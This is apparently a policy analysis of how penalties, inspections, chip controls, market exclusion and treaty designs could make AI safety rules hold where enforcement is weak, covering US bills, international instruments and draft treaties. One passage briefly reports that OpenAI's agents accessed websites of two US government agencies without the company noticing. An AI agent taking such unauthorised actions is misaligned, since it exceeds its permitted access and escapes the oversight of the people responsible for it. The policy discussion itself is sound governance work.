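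The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy, would put government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before internal use and before release. The models would have to meet government safety standards. In Becker's terms, the evaluators would raise the chance of discovery rather than the size of the fine. They would also give officials some of the technical knowledge that regulators usually lack, although evaluators who work beside a company's staff for years may come to share its outlook.

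The draft would make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. Unlike a fixed fine, this liability grows with the harm, but a developer cannot pay more than it owns. The FRONTIER Act defines a catastrophe as at least 50 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in damage. Some developers it covers could have revenues of little more than $50 million. For those companies, evaluators and the power to stop a model matter more than the threat of lawsuits.

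The SAFE AI Act would also let the Commerce Department's AI testing centre, CAISI, require companies to limit how fast their models' capabilities grow and keep specified levels of human oversight. Hashim and his co-authors think this would allow CAISI to ban fully automated AI research. The bill also includes civil penalties, according to the Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026).

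Hashim and colleagues think the bill's biggest weakness is that most of its measures would take 18 months to start, although the emergency power to halt a model would take effect almost immediately. It is the only one of the three bills with a Republican sponsor, but it has just one, which is little support for passage.

Other proposals use a similar mix. Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026) describes a bill from Representative Ted Lieu that would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to shut down a model in certain emergencies. A 2025 bill would have the Energy Department test advanced models and would fine companies at least $1 million a day for refusing to take part or breaking a ban on release. Biometric Update thought the fine was large enough to deter even the largest companies, but for the developer in the table the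 minimum would again be about 1.2% of revenue.

Anthropic has circulated its own draft bill. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, judges it much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and argues that it could make dangerous releases harder to prevent than they are now.

### International instruments

The main binding international text on AI is the Council of Europe's *Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights, Democracy and the Rule of Law*, which opened for signature in September 2024. It needs five ratifications, including three by Council of Europe members, to enter into force. Its parties agree to manage AI's risks to human rights, democracy and the rule of law, to provide remedies for victims and to set up or designate independent oversight bodies. They must also consider whether some uses of AI need a moratorium or a ban.

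The Council of Europe's AI convention leaves sanctions to its parties. It sets no minimum fine and does not require parties to criminalize any conduct. A party can choose whether to apply the convention's obligations directly to private companies or use other measures, and it need not apply the convention to activities that protect its national security. Each party reports to a conference of the parties, which can discuss problems and make recommendations but cannot punish a government that does nothing. By contrast, parties to the OECD's bribery convention must have dissuasive penalties, and reviewers check whether they use them.

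Other international commitments are voluntary. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 AI companies promised to publish safety frameworks and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below the limits they had set. The G7's code of conduct for developers of advanced AI recommends similar precautions, and the OECD publishes companies' reports on how they follow it. Neither the Seoul commitments nor the G7 code carries a penalty for noncompliance.

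CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* finds that international meetings have since turned towards investment and adoption, while rules on frontier models are converging on published safety frameworks. These rules give legal force to some of the voluntary promises. The Seoul commitments have no penalty of their own, but California can fine a developer covered by SB 53 for breaking its published framework.

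## What penalty design would make AI safety rules hold where enforcement is weakest?

AI safety rules would hold best in a country with weak enforcement if developers everywhere had to comply to keep access to chips and large markets, and if governments put most of their effort into finding violations. That country's own fines would then hardly matter. No group of governments has tried this on AI, so the case for it rests on calculation and on evidence from other fields.

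### A developer that can choose its base

Suppose a frontier developer has annual turnover of $40 billion and a 40% profit margin. By skipping a required safety test, it can release a model early and gain $1 billion. It has based itself in the jurisdiction with the weakest enforcement, where the chance of punishment is 2% and the fine is $1 million.

The developer also earns 30% of its revenue in another jurisdiction, the market state, which applies the same rule to anyone who sells there. The market state has a 30% chance of discovering and punishing the violation. It can fine the developer 3% of worldwide turnover, as the EU can, and bar it from the market for a year.

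| Penalty | Chance | Cost to the developer | Expected penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine at home | 2% | $1 million | $20,000 |
| Market state's fine | 30% | $1.2 billion | $360 million |
| A year without that market | 30% | $4.8 billion | $1.44 billion |

Only the exclusion makes skipping the test unprofitable on average. The market state's fine could do so alone if the chance of punishment rose to 85% and the developer paid at once. With a five-year delay and the same discounting as before, the fine would cost the developer less than the $1 billion gain, so even certain punishment would not deter it.

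The fine and the exclusion together would cost the developer $6 billion, which deters it if the chance of punishment is above about 17%. The developer could not avoid the penalties by moving to another country, because they depend on where it sells.

A small country has much less power over a developer. If it provided 5% of the developer's revenue, or $800 million a year, the developer might leave rather than pay a $1.2 billion fine. Small countries can solve this by acting together. At a 30% chance of punishment, one fine and a one-year exclusion from all their markets are enough to deter violations once the group provides a little over 13% of the developer's revenue.

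Exclusion also hurts the market state's own customers, so the developer may doubt that a ban would last. Washington lifted its ban on ZTE after three months. If the developer thinks a ban has only a one-in-three chance of going ahead, its expected penalty falls to $840 million and it skips the test.

The 30% is the least certain number, because the developer runs its tests, or fails to, in a country whose government may not let foreign inspectors in. If the market state's chance of finding out were also 2%, the combined expected penalty from the fine and the exclusion would be only $120 million.

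### The elements compared

A developer's home government can frustrate some penalties and has little power over others.

| Element | What it changes | Evidence from other fields | Does it need the home state's help? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspection and incident reporting | Chance of discovery | Fairly good: inspections did better than punishment alone in studies of corporate crime | Yes, for inspections on site |
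| Turnover-based fines by any market state | Size of the penalty | Mixed: companies cut their data use when the GDPR arrived, but tracking rebounded | No, if the developer has sales or assets there |
| Conditional access to chips, cloud computing and markets | Size of the penalty, and whether the violation is possible | Mixed: ZTE replaced its managers, but smugglers moved hundreds of thousands of chips | No |
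| Prison for concealment and knowing breach | The decision-maker's own risk | Suggestive: mostly managers' answers to surveys | Yes, unless the person travels |
| Credit for self-disclosure | Chance of discovery | Mostly theory | No |
| Whistleblower rewards | Chance of discovery | Some, from American fraud cases | No, but the whistleblower may need asylum |
| Peer review with published lists | The home state's own enforcement | Fairly good for new laws, weaker for conduct | It works on the home state |

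### Finding the violation

An incident-reporting rule works only if developers know what they have to report. The European Commission counts serious cybersecurity breaches among the "serious incidents" that developers of the riskiest models must report under the EU AI Act. But the Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* points out that neither the Commission's guidelines nor the voluntary code that repeats this reading is binding. A developer that did not report a breach could argue that the Act did not cover it.

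Developers also cannot report what they have not noticed. OpenAI confirmed that its agents had accessed websites of two American government agencies, an intrusion the company did not notice at the time (Görgen, 2026, *The AI “owners” are in and out of control*). The rule needs to cover monitoring as well as reporting. Otherwise a developer can lower its risk of being penalized by watching its systems less closely, the same perverse incentive that Arlen found in strict corporate liability.

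Pre-release testing has a similar weakness if developers can release a model whenever the evaluator misses its deadline. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) criticises a proposed American framework of this kind, in which the government's testing centre, CAISI, would evaluate every frontier model but could not block a release. A country with weak enforcement could formally comply with such a rule and still allow untested releases by giving its evaluators no staff. If developers instead had to wait until the test was finished, an understaffed agency would delay its own country's developers, who would then have a reason to lobby for more funding for the agency.

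The United States has only about five frontier developers, by the institute's count, so the government could keep inspectors at all of them, which BIS could never do with exporters.

Whistleblowers can report violations in places that inspectors cannot reach. The economists Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales found in 2010 that employees exposed 41% of the corporate frauds they studied in American health care and 14% in other industries. The law often pays health care informants a share of what the government recovers, which may help explain the gap, although health care may differ in other ways. The US Securities and Exchange Commission pays whistleblowers 10% to 30% of what it collects in larger cases. At those rates, a $1.2 billion fine would bring a whistleblower at least $120 million, which could tempt even a well-paid researcher in any country.

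Governments may find it hard to accept whistleblower payments in a treaty. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, propose asylum for whistleblowers and their families and would make non-disclosure agreements unenforceable against them. They leave out payments, noting that these might look like paying citizens to defect on their own countries.

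Inspectors must also know which buildings to inspect. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, divide enforcing a limit on AI training into three tasks: monitoring known chips, tracking new ones and finding hidden ones. They conclude that finding hidden chips will be the first of these to become impossible, as better algorithms allow dangerous models to be trained with less computing power. Satellites can reliably spot data centres that draw more than about 10 megawatts, which is roughly 10,000 H100s, but may miss smaller ones.

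At full speed, those 10,000 H100s would take about 28 hours to perform 10²⁴ operations, the most that Scher and colleagues would allow in one training run. Real training is less efficient and might take three days. Epoch AI, using public sources and concentrating on large sites, has located data centres that hold about 15% of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips. Intelligence agencies can presumably do better, but Koopmanschap and Barten still think that hundreds of thousands of chips, and possibly millions, have no known owner.

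### Fines and exclusion

Every market state should be able to impose a fine based on worldwide turnover, without a lead regulator whose location the developer can choose. In the illustration, three market states that each had a 30% chance of imposing a 3% fine would produce an expected penalty of $1.08 billion, just enough to deter without any exclusion. The states would have to avoid crediting one another's fines, a practice that is common in bribery cases and makes settlement easier. They could reasonably compromise by crediting fines only for firms that reported themselves.

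Some authorities can already exclude a developer. The European Commission can order a company to withdraw a model, and the US government removed two of Anthropic's models in June 2026 without finding any breach. The US case is a poor example to copy, because arbitrary penalties weaken deterrence. Exclusion should follow a published finding that the developer broke a specific duty.

Cutting off chips works even on a developer with no foreign customers. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, the Taiwanese firm TSMC makes almost all advanced processors, three firms make the high-bandwidth memory those processors need, and the Dutch firm ASML alone makes the most advanced lithography machines. The governments of a few countries could therefore deny new chips to nearly any developer in the world. But chip smuggling into China suggests that a ban raises the price of chips and delays a developer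 without stopping it.

Cloud computing needs the same treatment, because a developer that cannot buy chips can rent them. Only one of the eight treaty proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare restricts cloud access for countries outside the agreement.

### Prison and self-disclosure

Prison should be reserved for people who hide a violation or knowingly commit one. Experts still disagree about what an adequate safety test is, so prosecutions over the quality of a test could repeat the mistake of the Ohkawara Kakohki case. That disagreement does not excuse a manager who falsifies test results or hides an incident from a regulator. The FRONTIER Act comes close to this limit, since it allows prison only for wilful breaches of an emergency order.

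The threat works badly across borders. Two of the men accused of smuggling Nvidia chips are fugitives, and a country that enforces safety rules weakly has little reason to extradite its developers' executives. Those executives could no longer travel to the market states, though, which may matter a lot to people who raise money and recruit there.

A regulator can easily set the credit for self-disclosure too high. Suppose the developer in the illustration has already skipped the test and gained $1 billion. If it stays silent, it expects to lose 30% of $6 billion, or $1.8 billion. If the market state offers to halve the fine and waive the exclusion, the developer will report, pay $600 million and keep a profit of $400 million. Other developers will notice that they can profit by skipping the test and then reporting it.

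If the market state waives only the exclusion, reporting a violation costs the firm $1.2 billion. This is still less than the expected cost of staying silent whenever the chance of discovery is above 20%, and the violation no longer makes money. Governments should therefore waive the exclusion for firms that report but keep the fine above the gain from the violation, as Arlen and Kraakman's theory would suggest.

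### Certifying whole countries

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes making trade conditional on certification by an International AI Organization, which would certify countries rather than companies. To be certified, a country would have to adopt the agreed safety standards into law and show that it could reliably enforce them. Participating countries would refuse imports of products whose supply chains include AI from uncertified countries, and could also refuse to sell those countries chips and other inputs.

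Under one version of the standards, each country would license three groups:

- developers of any model trained with more than about 10²⁴ operations, before they train it
- companies that do large-scale training, which would have to show good security and a record of compliance
- operators of data centres with more than about 1,000 advanced chips, which could not serve unlicensed developers

Aviation already works roughly this way. The International Civil Aviation Organization, a UN agency, audits how well each country supervises its airlines and publishes the results, but it cannot punish anyone. The American aviation regulator can bar a country's airlines if that country's oversight falls short of the UN agency's standards, and China and the EU have related policies. A government that wants its airlines to fly to the United States therefore has to run a competent safety authority.

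The scheme would penalize countries for weak enforcement, which fines on companies do not do. A country that attracted developers by not enforcing its rules would lose its certificate, and every developer based there, including the compliant ones, would lose its markets. That would give compliant firms a reason to press their government for stricter supervision, or to leave.

Punishing a country is expensive, and each government would rather leave it to others. To address this, Trager and colleagues also suggest making the trade restrictions a condition of certification, so that a country that did not exclude uncertified AI would lose its own certificate. Enforcement would then be the default, and governments would have to act together to avoid it. However, a few large markets could make this system collapse. If one of them left, others might follow in a cascade, since staying in would cut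 them off from that market.

In support, Trager and colleagues cite a review of international treaties which found that those with a trade component were much more likely to have their intended effects. This is only indirect evidence, because many of those treaties are about trade, which governments usually want anyway. Adding trade penalties to a safety treaty might not make it work. The Montreal Protocol on ozone-depleting chemicals is a closer precedent. It restricted trade in those chemicals with countries outside the agreement, and every UN member eventually joined, though rich countries also paid poorer ones to switch to substitutes.

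Certification also needs a shared definition of what the rules cover. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) found that the jurisdictions address much the same subjects but define them differently. Of the 17 that define general-purpose AI, only the EU and South Korea define it by a property of the model itself, with a numerical threshold. Inspectors could check a threshold the same way everywhere, whereas two governments can read a written description differently and both think they comply.

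The data-centre rule poses a harder problem because a country could pass an audit of its laws and then not apply them to a favoured company. *Local Detours on a Narrow Path* uses cases from Chinese technology, finance and energy policy to argue that domestic politics can defeat enforcement. It criticises *A Narrow Path*, a plan from the campaign group ControlAI, for assuming that national AI regulators will be independent of politicians. Trager and colleagues would have auditors check outcomes, as the FATF does, and would let small countries ask the international body to monitor firms for them.

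### Draft treaties and what they rely on

The most detailed draft treaty, by Scher and colleagues, comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American research organisation that believes superintelligence, AI far more capable than people at every mental task, would probably cause human extinction. The treaty would rely on inspection, with force only as a last resort. The United States and China would lead a coalition that bans training runs above 10²⁴ operations and monitors those above 10²². Any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s would have to be kept in a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s running constantly would need about two years to reach the ban's threshold.

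Under the draft treaty, each country would punish its own researchers for forbidden work, with penalties that must be strong enough to deter but are otherwise unspecified. Any member could request a "challenge inspection" of a suspicious site in another member's territory, and the host would have to grant access within 24 hours. If the coalition's Executive Council found a breach, it could call for sanctions or make the country give up AI hardware. As a last resort, any member with credible evidence could take "protective actions", from cyber sabotage to military strikes, and the other members would promise not to retaliate. The promise covers only members, and MIRI's *Summary* (2026) notes that the treaty would not oblige them to act against non-members.

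The United States and China, which do most frontier AI development, could each block a challenge inspection of their own sites, because they are the Council's first two members and it must approve every such inspection by consensus. Each would have an independent verification programme and full access to the coalition's data, which partly makes up for this, but neither programme includes the right to enter a building. The draft therefore depends on intelligence and the threat of force against these two countries.

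Other proposals choose different elements:

- *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) relies on audits. Above a computing threshold, a network of national AI safety institutes would check the model, its security and the developer's management, and could pause development.
- Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, considers a cap on training that China and the NATO countries sign without any power to switch off each other's chips. The main reason for a great power to comply would then be its reputation.
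- *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) relies on the chips themselves, with mechanisms built into them to prove how they are used and an international body to audit disputed cases.
- *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) looks at how governments could check that banned research has stopped inside member countries, which no count of chips would reveal.
- Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)*, argue that the process of developing and deploying a model can be limited in ways that outsiders can verify and audit.

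Almost all of this work concerns detecting violations. Of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare, seven include on-site inspectors, seven a register of chip locations, five whistleblower protections, three export controls on AI chips, and two efforts to detect illegal chip trading. The focus on detection partly reflects the scope of their comparison, which covered technical mechanisms and left out the institutions that would impose penalties. Inspection deserves the emphasis, but when an inspector finds a violation in a country with weak enforcement, some penalty needs to follow.

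### Hard cases

When the state is the violator, domestic penalties have little force. A government that runs a secret AI project will not fine itself, and market exclusion means little to a military laboratory with no customers. Trager and colleagues leave military AI out of their scheme for similar reasons. Other countries can still refuse to supply chips, impose sanctions on the wider economy or use force. The nuclear record is not encouraging, since North Korea left the Non-Proliferation Treaty, tested a bomb and continued its programme under UN sanctions. Scher and colleagues suggest that the United States and China could install switches in each other's data centres that would let either country permanently shut down the other's chips. Neither would need a court ruling or a vote to act, but each would be giving its rival the power to destroy an industry, and the switches would work only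 on chips that both sides knew about.

**The developer has few assets.** At a 30% chance of punishment, a new company with $200 million faces an expected penalty of at most $60 million, however large the legal penalty. Shavell's solution was to act before the harm occurs. A country could refuse a training licence to a company that has not set aside money for penalties. It could also hold the cloud provider responsible, as Trager and colleagues propose, because a provider with billions in revenue has far more to lose than its customer. Only two of the eight proposals require providers to check who their customers are.

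Once a developer publishes its model's weights, a withdrawal order is useless, and a developer that gives its model away may have few sales to lose. Regulators can still penalise the developer through its training licence before publication, and afterwards they can penalise the companies that host the model or build products on it. A rule against importing products that contain uncertified AI would apply to these companies even if regulators could not penalise the developer. It would not stop a criminal from running the model on rented chips, which takes far less computing power than training does.

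*The Open-Weight Paradox* argues that restricting access to models may undermine safety, so it proposes checks on the hardware and leaves the models open. These checks help only while dangerous uses need enough chips to be noticeable.

**A rival bloc has its own chips and customers.** Suppose the developer in the illustration earned only 2% of its revenue in the market state. A year's exclusion would cost it $320 million, and the expected penalty would be $96 million. It could leave that market and ignore the fine. If its chips were also made in its own bloc, outsiders would have almost nothing to withhold.

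Penalties on firms cannot close this gap, so the bloc's own government has to want the rule. Scher and colleagues estimate that a pause by the United States alone would gain about six months before a Chinese company caught up, while a pause by both countries alone might gain a couple of years. This is the main argument for bringing China in at the start, even if that means weaker terms. In case the agreement fails, Finke's proposal would let members withdraw at four months' notice, because the fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about that long. Scher and colleagues would require twelve months' notice and make a departing country give up its large chip clusters.

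If an AI accident could kill millions of people, a later fine would not help the victims, and the developer may no longer exist to pay it. The penalty therefore has to apply to an earlier step, such as training without a licence, and officials have to discover that step while they can still stop it. The MIRI draft treats any unauthorised training above its limits as an attempt to build superintelligence, so nobody has to prove intent or wait for damage.

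Even that draft may be too slow. A country that receives a complaint would have five days to explain itself, and one more day to admit inspectors if the Council ordered a challenge inspection. A hidden cluster of 10,000 H100s could finish a forbidden run in half that time. One such run would not be a catastrophe, since developers had already trained models with several times as much computing power by 2025. The danger would come from a much larger run, which would give inspectors weeks to respond, or from better algorithms that let a small run produce an equally capable model.

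### The case against punishment

Heavy penalties may provoke retaliation. A country whose developers lose a market can ban foreign developers in return or forbid its companies to cooperate with foreign investigators, as China's blocking rules already allow. Certification would probably provoke less retaliation than a fine on one company, because every country would face the same test and auditors would publish the results. But governments would have to believe that the auditors were neutral. Trager and colleagues warn that some countries may use an international inspectorate to learn their rivals' technical secrets, as is believed to have happened with nuclear inspections.

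Punishment can also make developers less candid. An engineer who thinks an incident report could cost the company a market will word it carefully or not write it. South Korean firms responded to the threat of prison partly by producing paperwork to protect their executives. By contrast, American pilots have been able since the 1970s to report their own accidental mistakes confidentially to NASA, and the aviation regulator generally does not penalise a pilot who reported promptly. AI regulators could do the same for honest incident reports and save their penalties for developers that hide incidents.

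The most serious objection is that countries may refuse to join. In September 2026 President Trump told the UN General Assembly that the United States "totally rejects" any global scheme to control AI (Borenstein, 2026, *Is it 'killer robots' or 'super intelligence'?*). A week later he and the heads of the largest AI companies signed a "morally binding" pact at the White House. Görgen points out that no public authority receives reports or can impose sanctions under the pact, and Wheeler (2026), in *Trump's 'morally binding' AI pact is not enough*, objects that the companies may define their own oversight. For now, the country with the most advanced developers may be the one where enforcement is weakest, at least for international rules.

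Finke expects governments to avoid treaties that take away too much of their freedom to change their minds, especially on AI, where their view of the risks may shift quickly. There is a trade-off between a strict agreement that few countries sign and a loose one that does little. *Treaty-Following AI* adds that even governments that joined in good faith would face intrusive monitoring, and would need some way to enforce any promise to share AI's benefits. Without such enforcement, poorer countries may reasonably ask why they should face penalties for weak supervision when rich ones face none for keeping the gains.

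Advocates of a treaty answer that the danger alone should persuade governments. *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence* (Miotti, 2026) argues that no country has an interest in building AI that could wipe out humanity. But this argument can persuade only governments that believe in the danger. Chatham House's *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (2026) suggests that rapid progress may become politically possible only after a crisis.

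Large markets can start enforcing safety rules before there is a global agreement. The EU can already fine developers based anywhere and exclude them from its market, and other markets could adopt the same test and recognise each other's findings. Trager and colleagues favour starting with a small group that others can join later. Such a group would have little power over a government's secret project or a rival bloc, but it could penalise a commercial developer that had moved abroad to avoid a safety test.
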